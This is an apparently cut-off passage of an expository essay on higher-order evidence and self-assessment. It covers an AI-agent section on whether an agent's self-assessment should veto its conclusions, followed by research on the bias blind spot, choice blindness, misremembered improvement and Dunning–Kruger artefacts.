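Suppose several people disagree about the chance of rain, and each uses their own opinion to compare everyone's forecasts. Under some measures of accuracy, each will expect their own forecast to receive the lowest penalty, though they can't all have the best forecast. Other measures don't give this result. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, someone who thinks rain is 70% likely should expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% and only 0.30 for forecasting 100%, so she should expect to score better by overstating her confidence.

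Lewis ran into a similar problem with a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which differ in a number λ that controls how slowly they respond to evidence. For a question with two possible outcomes, the method gives a probability of (*r* + λ/2)/(*n* + λ), so the forecaster who treated the weather as a coin was using λ = 2. Lewis found that, under certain assumptions, exactly one method in the family is immodest, but sometimes it is the one with λ = 0. After a single rainy day, that method gives a probability of 1 to rain the next day. Lewis thought it unreasonable to adopt this method and concluded that we should reconsider the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy.

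A reasoner might instead conclude that it is reliably wrong. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. A person can easily believe that her sense of direction is unreliable and rely on it less. If she learns that it is anti-reliable, and that she usually turns left when she should turn right, she can use it by doing the opposite.

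It is hard to believe that one's own final opinions on a subject are usually wrong. Suppose Omar settles on an answer, then learns that his final opinions on such questions are usually wrong. If he changes his mind, his new opinion is also a final opinion, so the news counts against that too. If he is 90% confident in an answer, and knows that he is, he can give only a 10% probability to being wrong. On any yes-or-no question where he leans one way, he must think he is more likely right than wrong. He can easily believe, though, that Ines is usually wrong about the same questions.

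Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably consider herself. They hold that it is never rational to think oneself an anti-expert, someone whose opinions tend to be false. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disagrees, and describes cases in which real people become more rational by thinking they are anti-experts. The two sides may partly be talking about different kinds of agents, since real people don't always know exactly what they believe and may not notice when they slip back into a belief they had decided to distrust.

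### Warnings about one's own reasoning

Agents therefore need a way to respond when they learn that their thinking may have gone wrong. The philosopher David Christensen uses an example adapted from Adam Elga. Amelia is flying a plane and calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Sitka, Alaska. She then learns that she may be suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can spoil a pilot's reasoning without her noticing. In fact she is fine and her calculation is correct.

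The instrument readings are first-order evidence, because they bear directly on whether she has enough fuel. The news about hypoxia is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether her reasoning was sound. It doesn't bear directly on the fuel, but it seems to give her a reason to be less sure that she has enough.

Amelia might try to dismiss the warning by reasoning that she has enough fuel and her calculation gave that answer, so her mind is working properly. This argument is much like Roxanne's reasoning about her gauge, and Christensen's principle of Independence rules it out. Under that principle, a person assessing a challenge to one of her beliefs may not rely on the reasoning that led her to it. Amelia has to set her calculation aside and ask how often pilots at her altitude get such calculations wrong. If they do so half the time, she should start from that figure. She must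 still think about it with the same brain, so Independence reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it.

Philosophers disagree about what a reasoner should do if a warning is credible but happens to be misleading:

- **Give up the belief.** On "defeat" views, the warning destroys the justification that the instruments gave Amelia, even though she read them correctly. She should no longer believe that she has enough fuel.
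- **Give up the doubt.** On the "right-reason" view, which Michael Titelbaum defends, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. If Amelia's evidence supports her conclusion, she should keep it and drop the judgement that it is unjustified.
- **Keep both.** On "level-splitting" views, the instruments can justify her belief about the fuel while the warning justifies her in thinking that the belief is unjustified.

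It would be strange for Amelia to keep both her belief and her doubt about it, because she would then think "I have enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't support that". Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, by analogy with doing what one thinks one shouldn't. But giving up the belief has a drawback too, since people who always do so will abandon some correct conclusions because of doubts that turn out to be unfounded.

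### When self-assessment should not have the last word

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) examines this problem in AI agents that check their own work. An agent reads the source code of a widely used software library and soundly infers that an attacker could use one of its functions to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but identifies no particular error. The warning is misleading, but the agent cannot know that. Its "self-assessment", the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the library is vulnerable.

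A designer can stop an agent from holding conclusions that its own self-assessment rejects by adding a veto, a rule that withdraws every such conclusion. Defeat views favour the veto, the right-reason view favours the opposite response, and level-splitting views require neither. Agolli thinks the best argument for the veto is practical and does not depend on which of these views is right. If an agent cannot tell its self-assessment's misleading warnings from the accurate ones, it can only keep all the conclusions that draw warnings or drop them all. Dropping them all works better when most warnings are accurate.

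This argument relies on a premise Agolli calls No Discrimination: an agent cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better, across the cases it faces, than by always giving way to them. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has defended a similar premise about humans. To keep a belief only when the warning is wrong, a person would need to be sensitive to errors that she had failed to detect.

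Agolli argues that one process in an AI agent might be sensitive to an error that another misses. Suppose the process that decides which conclusions to keep uses an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound, but the agent's self-assessment cannot use that signal and has no record of how well that process has done. Agolli calls such an agent "dissociated".

To see how it could beat the veto, suppose 1,000 conclusions have each drawn a warning. The reasoning was sound in 100 cases and defective in 900, so the warnings are right 90% of the time. The agent gains one point for keeping a conclusion with sound reasoning, loses one for keeping a conclusion with defective reasoning, and scores zero for dropping either.

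- Dropping everything scores 0.
- Keeping everything scores 100 − 900 = −800.
- If the signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones, keeping only the conclusions with the signal scores 95 − 45 = +50.

Agolli then gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on one step of the reasoning. The self-assessment approves the 60 conclusions with a favourable result, because 40 of them are well-founded, and rejects the rest.

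| Internal signal | Check result | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keep | Approve |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keep | Reject |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drop | Approve |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Drop | Reject |

The self-assessment is right in about 920 of the 1,000 cases, but giving it a veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37. The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those (56%).

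The cause is a selection effect. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal usually means the reasoning was sound. The disagreements therefore contain an unusually large share of the self-assessment's mistakes. The self-assessment's overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because most of it comes from the 836 bad conclusions the agent would have dropped anyway.

This example shows that No Discrimination can fail, but whether it does depends on the numbers. If the signal were present in 11% of the defective cases instead of 5%, the agent would keep 99 bad conclusions and 95 good ones, and would do better to drop them all. If the warnings were right 95% of the time and the signal were as reliable as in the original example, keeping the conclusions with the signal would score 0, the same as dropping them all.

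The self-assessment's rejections are still useful, even though most of them are wrong. Suppose the agent earns a further point for each sound conclusion it reports and loses one for each ill-founded conclusion. It can also give up 0.2 points to verify a conclusion first and withhold it if it is ill-founded. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 1 in 39 of those the self-assessment approves is ill-founded, compared with 44 in 101 of those it rejects. Verifying only the rejected ones brings the total for keeping and reporting to 123.8 points, compared with 100 for reporting everything unchecked. The veto would earn 74 on the same scoring.

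Agolli objects to removing the conflict by training the agent until its conclusions and self-assessment agree, because the conflict alone doesn't show which of them needs correcting. In another of the paper's cases, an auditing agent concludes that a company has paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. In its self-assessment, the agent rightly rejects this conclusion, but it keeps the conclusion anyway. From outside, this agent shows the same conflict as the one that found the vulnerability, yet the auditing agent should drop its conclusion. Training for agreement could also teach an agent to approve whatever conclusions it keeps, which would make its self-assessment uninformative.

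Agolli's alternative is the principle of Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, it should re-examine the conclusion but need not withdraw it. A designer should let the self-assessment force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this makes the agent better at telling sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment should also be able to learn from the internal signal, or from the agent's record of keeping conclusions, while still making its own checks. Using the record isn't bootstrapping if someone has compared it with the facts. Doubt can be a good reason to delay an irreversible action even when it isn't a good reason to give up the belief.

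The example is arithmetic, so it doesn't need testing, but applying it to real AI systems depends on two empirical claims. The first is that an agent can have a signal that separates sound from defective reasoning and still guides what it keeps after a credible warning. The second is that the agent's self-assessment can lack access to that signal. Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown both together.

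Agolli's argument depends on a signal of sound reasoning, which no study has yet measured. The closest evidence is about whether answers are correct. Agolli cites work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, who trained classifiers to detect a language model's errors from its internal states. For one model on one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's own assessment of its answers scored 0.74. The model therefore contained information about its errors that its self-assessment didn't fully reflect. But correctness is an imperfect guide to sound reasoning, since bad reasoning can reach a true conclusion and misleading information can lead good reasoning to a false one.

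To look for an internal signal, Agolli proposes giving agents investigations whose soundness the researchers already know, including some that reach true conclusions through poor reasoning and some that reach false conclusions through good reasoning. The researchers would vary how accurate the warnings are separately from how credible they seem, then strengthen or suppress the signal inside the agent. If Agolli is right about how such agents work, altering the signal should change which conclusions the agent keeps but not its self-assessment.

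## How well do people detect their own bias?

Psychologists have studied warnings much like the one Amelia receives about hypoxia. The researchers describe a common bias in human judgement, then ask people whether it affects their own. Most people accept that the bias exists and see it in others, but think it affects them less. This is called the bias blind spot.

A bias here is a tendency to err in one direction. People with a self-serving bias, for example, take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures.

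### What people say after a warning

Pronin, Lin and Ross reported the first studies of the blind spot in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In one of their three initial surveys, 24 Stanford students read about eight biases and rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

Stanford students might reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare their susceptibility to bias with their classmates'. The gap shrank, with students rating themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85 on average. They didn't claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking, or the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a job will take. Pronin and colleagues thought this was because people eventually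 notice these failings in themselves but may never notice a self-serving bias.

A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport fitted this explanation. They thought they were less prone than others to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, but about equally prone to more noticeable ones. However, most of the hard-to-notice biases were also more embarrassing, so the answers could reflect a lack of awareness, a wish to look good, or both.

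In the second study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 of them rated themselves better than average. After reading that 70–80% of people do this, they predicted how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 expected a less favourable rating than they had given themselves, while 63% expected the same rating and 13% expected a better one.

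Some of the 79 were presumably right, but if half of the 91 students were better than average, at most 46 of the 79 (58%) could have been right. The students didn't know this figure, but they could have made a similar calculation from the warning. If 75% of people rate themselves above average and only half are, at most two in three of those ratings can be right. A student who followed Christensen's principle of Independence would have set aside her reasons for rating herself highly and started from a figure like that. She might still have thought herself better than average, but with less confidence.

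The third study used 20 pairs of students who had not met before. Each pair took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly gave one student a false high score and the other a false low score. In 15 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. The researchers then described this bias to the students and asked how much the scores had influenced their own and their partners' opinions of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students in these 15 pairs rated the influence at 4.30 on average for their partners and 3.57 for themselves.

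These ratings can't all be accurate. Each of the 30 students was also somebody's partner, so the true average influence must be the same for "self" and "partner". In this respect, the third study is stronger evidence of error than the surveys, where the students might really have been less biased than the average American. But the sample was small, and when the researchers asked a second question that named the bias, the difference between self and partner ratings was slight enough to be due to chance.

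### The replication

FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, which Chandrashekar and colleagues published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2021. They repeated the surveys and the second study with much larger samples. The comparison of self and others included 45 students in Hong Kong and two groups of Americans recruited online, one of 303 people and one of 621.

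Combining the three samples gave an effect size of *d* = −1.00 for biases. Here, *d* is the average of each person's self-rating minus their rating of other people, divided by the standard deviation of these differences, which measures how widely they spread around the average. The minus sign means that people rated themselves as less biased on average. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 84% of people rate themselves as less biased than others. The plausible range for *d*, from −1.33 to −0.67, corresponds to about 91% to 75% of people.

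For procrastination and the other ordinary shortcomings, *d* was −0.34, or about 63% of people on the same assumption. The original survey did not find that people rated themselves as less prone to these shortcomings than others, probably because 30 students were too few to detect an effect of this size. The replication clearly found the blind spot, and it was larger for biases than for shortcomings, as Pronin and colleagues had predicted, although FORRT records the outcome as "mixed".

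The warning was little more effective the second time. In the largest sample, only 18% of participants said their self-ratings were more favourable than objective measurements would be. That figure isn't quite comparable with the original 24%, because the sample included people who had never claimed to be better than average.

### Why people miss their own biases

One proposed explanation is that people check themselves for bias by searching their thoughts, where it may not show up. Suppose Ines loses a mark on question 12 and argues that the answer key is wrong. Omar suspects that she just wants the mark. Ines searches her thoughts for this motive, finds only arguments about the question, and concludes that she is unbiased. But even if she is being honest, her wish for the mark may have affected which arguments occurred to her and how good they seemed, without her noticing. Psychologists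 call mistaken trust in such a search the introspection illusion.

Another explanation, called naive realism, is that people assume they see things as they really are. If the key looks plainly wrong to Ines, she needs to explain why Omar disagrees, and bias is an easy explanation. Omar can explain her view the same way, and Pronin and colleagues suggest that such mutual accusations help conflicts escalate.

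The two explanations fit together. Ines can't observe the processes that shape her view, so she feels that she sees the facts directly. She can't observe Omar's processes either, but she infers that something distorted his view because he reached a different answer.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested the introspection explanation, among others, in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. Their two experiments had 1,057 participants in all, and both found a blind spot of about half a point on a seven-point scale. An earlier experiment by Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people rely more on introspection when judging their own bias and more on general behaviour when judging other people's. Mandel and colleagues asked 404 people how much they had used each method, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

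| Person judged | Looking for thoughts and motives | Considering how people generally behave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oneself | 4.38 | 4.67 |
| The average participant | 4.35 | 4.80 |

People said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection when judging both themselves and others, though the difference was smaller for themselves. Those who leaned more towards introspection when judging themselves had slightly larger blind spots, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation between people. That is weak support for the introspection explanation. However, the measure depends on people's own reports of how they reached their judgements. If the explanation is right that introspection is unreliable, those reports may be unreliable too.

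Mandel and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the blind spot is largely a product of how researchers ask the question. In a typical questionnaire, participants read that people show a certain bias, then rate how much the average person shows it. A cooperative participant repeats what she has just read. When she rates herself, she is free to answer as she likes, because the statement was about people in general. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, and 50% gave themselves one. Self-ratings also varied more from person to person than ratings of others did.

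The conversational explanation predicts both patterns, but a real blind spot would also produce them. If people think they are less biased than others, fewer of them will rate themselves above the midpoint. Self-ratings should vary more in any case, because they describe hundreds of different people, while the ratings of others all describe the same average participant.

Pronin and colleagues' first survey provides better evidence for the conversational explanation. The students also rated one of their parents, and they thought their parents less biased than the average American and about as biased as themselves. This suggests that people may be harsh mainly about an anonymous average. The students may also have been reluctant to criticise their parents, which is Pronin and colleagues' explanation. Mandel and colleagues propose asking about close friends and acquaintances, which would help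 to separate these possibilities.

The conversational explanation fits the third of the original studies less well, because the students in that study compared themselves with a specific partner who had just reacted to the test in the opposite way, and whose score and opinion they could see.

### Giving reasons for a choice one didn't make

Experiments on "choice blindness" test introspection more directly, because the experimenter knows what a person chose and can compare that choice with the person's explanation. For *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

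Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. The figure rises to no more than 26% if it includes switches that participants claimed afterwards to have noticed. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Raters found the explanations for switched faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. A few participants did mention features of the face they had originally preferred, so the first choice still had some influence.

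People also often fail to notice when something they chose by taste or smell has been swapped. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped the jam or tea that shoppers had chosen for another, then asked them to try their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

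These participants confidently explained their choice whether or not the photograph they held was the one they had picked, so a confident explanation is poor evidence that a person knows why she made a choice. The result does not show that people always invent their reasons. Outside a laboratory, the photograph in someone's hand is nearly always the one she picked, so she has little need to check.

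Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their moral opinions are reversed. They asked 160 people in a park to fill in a questionnaire on a clipboard. Some rated general moral principles, and others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime. When the participants turned back to the first page, a glued slip of paper had come off, exposing new versions of the statements. Their ratings were unchanged, but two of the three statements they then discussed now meant the opposite. A person who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed.

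The participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, usually on the spot, by saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of them accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the conversations without knowing the original ratings. For 53% of the participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

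People were more likely to correct a reversal when they had a strong opinion about the statement, shown by a rating near either end of the scale. Even when they had given the most extreme rating possible, though, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals.

The topical issues were prominent in the Swedish news, and the average undetected reversal moved an opinion by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale, which makes it less likely that the participants had no real opinions to misreport. The researchers suggest, more charitably, that people can see merit on both sides of a hard question and are open to changing their minds. They may be right, but someone who sincerely defends a view because she thinks she already holds it is still mistaken about herself.

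According to the Choice Blindness Lab, the Lund University group behind this research, the mistake can change what people later prefer, because it leaves them with false beliefs about their past choices. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that people also make the opposite mistake, confidently rejecting outcomes they had wanted when they had reached them through an incorrect action.

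### Whether ability and expertise help

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, larger blind spots. They also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

West and colleagues say that most biases become weaker as ability rises, so their results do not show that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points this out and criticises a magazine article for misreading the results that way. Some biases do not weaken with ability. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that intelligence has very little relation to myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when producing or weighing arguments.

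Mandel and colleagues also found larger blind spots among people who did better on a reasoning test. The correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the first of their two experiments, this seemed to be because people with higher scores rated themselves as less biased, and in the second because they rated others as more biased.

This result would be no cause for concern if clever people were right to think they were less biased, so the second experiment also tested for six biases directly. People with higher ability showed less of three of them, including anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand influences a later estimate. But the size of a person's blind spot predicted how biased they were for only one of the six biases. Each participant saw only one version of each task, which gives a crude measure of an individual's bias, so the experiment could have missed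 a weak connection.

In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues developed a questionnaire that measures how strongly a person shows the blind spot. They found that the blind spot is distinct from intelligence and decision-making ability. Only one of their 661 participants claimed to be more biased than the average person, according to JBHE's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015). In *Researchers find everyone has a bias blind spot* (2015), Scopelliti says that people with larger blind spots are also less accurate at judging their abilities relative to others and listen less to advice.

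Mandel and colleagues mention surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as much more of a problem for other forensic experts than for themselves. This suggests that people can miss their own bias even in a field where they have expert training, though such training might still help more than general intelligence does. Moral philosophers are another test case because they are trained to examine their own judgements.

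In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics moral puzzles about sacrificing one person to save several. People's verdicts on such puzzles depend partly on the order in which they read them, although the order has no bearing on what is right. The order affected the philosophers as much as the other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues did no better, nor did those who said they already had a stable opinion. Making participants wait and think about different versions of the case didn't reduce the effect either.

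Feeling objective may even make a person's bias worse. In *"I think it, therefore it's true"* (2007), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen led some participants to think of themselves as objective before they evaluated job candidates. These participants discriminated more by gender, particularly if they already believed gender stereotypes or had just seen material meant to bring stereotypes to mind. Uhlmann and Cohen suggest that people who feel objective treat whatever they think as a valid basis for action. The finding about stereotype material doesn't deserve much weight, because it relied on priming (exposing people to cues that influence them without their noticing), and many priming results in social psychology have failed to replicate.

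### When a favourable self-rating is correct

Some people are right to say that they are less biased than average, and this could even be true of most people. Suppose nine people each make two biased judgements a day and a tenth person makes twelve. The average is three, so nine of the ten could truthfully say that they are below it. A survey of this group would seem to reveal a large blind spot, even though everyone had compared themselves with the average correctly.

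This can't explain the results from pairs of students, for the reason given earlier. It also doesn't show that people know how they compare with others. If nearly everyone gives the same favourable answer, we can learn little from that answer about who is right.

Another objection is that some of the "biases" aren't errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many of them are sensible shortcuts when information and time are limited. With little data, for example, a simple rule that ignores some of it can predict better than a complex rule, because the complex rule also fits accidents in the data. As with the learners in the no-free-lunch example, a rule's success depends on the problems a person actually meets. Gigerenzer also disputes what some of the standard tests measure. In one, many people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk, which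 is impossible because every feminist bank clerk is a bank clerk. But far fewer people make this mistake when asked how many women out of 100 fit each description.

If Gigerenzer is right, a person who denies having one of these biases may mean only that her judgements usually work, which may be true. His objection is weaker against choice blindness and the order effects found in philosophers, since no sensible shortcut makes a moral verdict depend on the order of the questions.

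All of these studies are about humans, most of them students, volunteers or paid participants in a few rich countries. They support step 4 of the claim about perfect objectivity for humans, but they can't show that every possible reasoner would have a blind spot. The two main psychological explanations depend on people lacking access to the processes that produce their judgements, and tending to mistake their own view for reality. A reasoner that kept a complete record of those processes, or had no self-image to protect, might not make the same mistakes. It might make others, because having a complete record doesn't guarantee recognising a bias in it.

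### Training

People can also learn to be less biased. For *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people either play a computer game or watch a video about particular biases. The game let players practise and gave them personal feedback on their mistakes. It reduced the biases by about a third or more immediately, and by about a quarter or more two months later. The video generally had smaller effects.

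The biases in these experiments included the blind spot itself and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. Improvement on confirmation bias is easier to interpret because the test measures how people handle evidence, whereas people can lower their blind-spot score just by learning to say that they are as biased as everyone else. If West and colleagues are right that having no blind spot doesn't protect people from other biases, this admission may make people's self-descriptions more accurate without improving their decisions.

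A person's blind spot about her own bias could still matter indirectly, because someone who thinks she is unbiased has little reason to accept help. Scopelliti reports that people with larger blind spots are less likely to learn from training that would reduce their biases. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that shrinking someone's blind spot first would make the training work better.

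## How well do people judge whether they have improved?

To know whether a training programme worked, people need measurements of themselves from before and after it, and the earlier measurement is usually a memory.

She may overrate her present ability, for the same reasons that she underrates her own bias. That error would do little harm if it stayed constant. Suppose her ability rises from 50 to 55 on some scale, and she always overrates her present ability by 10 points. If she wrote down her rating before and after the programme, she would record 60 and then 65, and correctly conclude that she had gained 5 points. If she relies on memory instead, and remembers her earlier ability as 45, she will think she has gained 20.

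People partly infer how they used to be from how they are now. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* uses the term "direct-access fallacy" for the mistaken belief that people can recall their past attitudes unaltered.

### Remembering a worse past

In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed how this can lead people to believe in an improvement that never happened. They asked students who wanted to study better to rate their study skills, then randomly assigned some to a study-skills course and the rest to a waiting list. After the course, both groups rated themselves again and tried to recall their original ratings.

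The students who had taken the course remembered their original ratings as lower than they really were, while those on the waiting list made no systematic error. The course group also reported more improvement and expected better grades than the waiting-list group. Their grades turned out no better, but months later they remembered getting better grades than they had.

Conway and Ross thought that the students were relying on a belief that courses help. A student who believes this and finds her skills only fair at the end of a course can conclude that they must have been poor at the start. The course may have helped in ways that grades didn't reflect, since grades are a crude measure of study skills. But that wouldn't explain why the students misremembered ratings they had written down themselves.

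In *From chump to champ*, Wilson and Ross (2001) argued that people make this kind of error because belittling their distant past selves helps them keep a good opinion of themselves. In their studies, participants criticized those past selves more than their present ones, even when ratings made at the time showed no improvement.

Researchers dispute whether people think worse of their past selves in order to flatter themselves. *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach, 2024) assumes that good qualities are common and much alike, while bad ones are rarer and more varied. If so, the qualities a person shares with her past self will tend to be good, and those that differ will more often be bad. She could therefore think worse of her past self just by noticing differences, without any wish to flatter herself.

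The effect may also be less dependable than the original studies suggest. *Change Over Time*, a paper on the website of Gustavus Adolphus College, reports a failed replication in which participants rated themselves, people close to them and acquaintances the same in the present as 3.5 months earlier. That is a short time for a past self to come to seem distant, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

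### Expecting little further change

People may also underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 7,519 adults to describe their current personality in a questionnaire. They then randomly assigned them to answer it again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from that decade of life. The researchers found the same pattern for values, such as the importance of success or security, and for preferences, such as a favourite food or hobby.

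To check whether the older people had exaggerated how much they had changed, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the agreement between the two measurements was 0.52. The agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. This suggests that the error was in the predictions, but Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the separate survey used a different questionnaire and that nobody had followed the same people to see whether their predictions came true.

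The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another objection, which Berreby describes on the website Big Think. Suppose a woman thinks each of five preferences has a 30% chance of changing. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so when asked about them separately she predicts no changes, although she expects one or two overall and puts the chance of at least one at 83%. Her answers would look like an illusion of stability even though she had made no mistake.

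Quoidbach and colleagues had partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap remained. The gap isn't universal, however. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they remembered, but Chinese participants expected about as much.

People make this mistake about others too. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime for people in general. The respondents rated personality as changing less than nearly everything else, including health and income. But in surveys that followed nearly 167,000 people in four countries, average personality changed about as much as many of those other things, and often more.

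Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, surveyed the same 155 American students at the start and end of a year, and followed 203 students for four months around their graduation. Each student predicted their later answers and afterwards tried to recall their earlier ones.

The students underestimated how much their answers would change, in either direction. Ellenberg's objection weakens this evidence too, because an answer that varies from day to day counts as change even if the person has stayed the same. The only measure that didn't show the pattern was a ten-question personality test, which gave more repeatable results than the researchers' five-question version.

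The students also predicted more improvement than they achieved, which neither of those problems explains. They expected some of their traits to improve but rarely expected any to get worse. Looking back, they judged their improvement about right on average, though students in the year-long study, unlike those in the shorter one, exaggerated it.

### When chance imitates misjudgement

Researchers can be wrong about how well people judge themselves. The best-known dispute concerns the Dunning–Kruger effect. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic had on average outscored only 12% of their fellow students, but thought they had outscored 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to recognise this.

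But much of this pattern can arise by chance. Suppose 100 students are equally good at logic, so only luck separates their scores. They all know this, so each guesses that she beat half of the others. The table shows what happens if we sort them by score, and what happens if everyone is slightly overconfident and guesses 60% instead.

| Group, by score | Share of students beaten, on average | Error if everyone guesses 50% | Error if everyone guesses 60% |
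| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom quarter | about 12% | 38 points too high | 48 points too high |
| Second quarter | about 37% | 13 points too high | 23 points too high |
| Third quarter | about 62% | 12 points too low | 2 points too low |
| Top quarter | about 87% | 37 points too low | 27 points too low |

If people all had the same ability and the same opinion of it, the lowest scorers on a test would still seem to greatly overestimate themselves, and the highest scorers would seem to underestimate themselves. This is due to regression to the mean. An extreme score is usually partly due to luck, so any second measurement, including a person's own guess, tends to be closer to the average.

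In *The Dunning–Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test results, using methods that avoid this artefact. They found no sign that less able people were especially bad at judging themselves. But Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic tests with thousands of people, and their results best fitted a model in which low scorers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. So the effect may be real, but the famous graph of guesses against scores is poor evidence for it.

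In one of Kruger and Dunning's original experiments, a short lesson in logic made low scorers more accurate about how badly they had done on a test they had already taken. A person who thinks less of her past self after learning something, like the woman embarrassed by her old opinions, may therefore be judging that self more accurately. Conway and Ross's students, by contrast, were trying to recall a number and got it wrong.

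Regression to the mean can also be mistaken for improvement. Suppose Omar usually scores about 70, gets 55 on a bad day and takes up meditation. His next score will probably be nearer 70 whether or not meditation helps, but he may think meditation raised it. Conway and Ross controlled for this by comparing students with others on a waiting list, who would also have recovered from a bad patch.

The same problem affects one of Molouki and colleagues' findings. They split the year-long group into students whose personality ratings had fallen and students whose ratings had risen.

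| Students | Average predicted change | Average actual change | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings went down | +3.6 | −12.3 | 15.9 too high |
| Ratings went up | +7.7 | +13.1 | 5.3 too low |

The table shows that the students were too hopeful overall. They predicted an average gain of about 5.7 points, but the real average was 0.3. The table doesn't show whether the students who declined were worse at predicting, even though their average error was much larger. They and the rest of the sample were almost equal in number, so an overall excess of about 5.3 points has to make one group's error about 10.6 points larger than the other's, however the individual students reasoned.

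### Programmers and their AI tools

Sometimes people judge improvement by comparing what happened with something they never experienced. For example, a programmer who has finished a task with an AI tool can only guess how long it would have taken without the tool.

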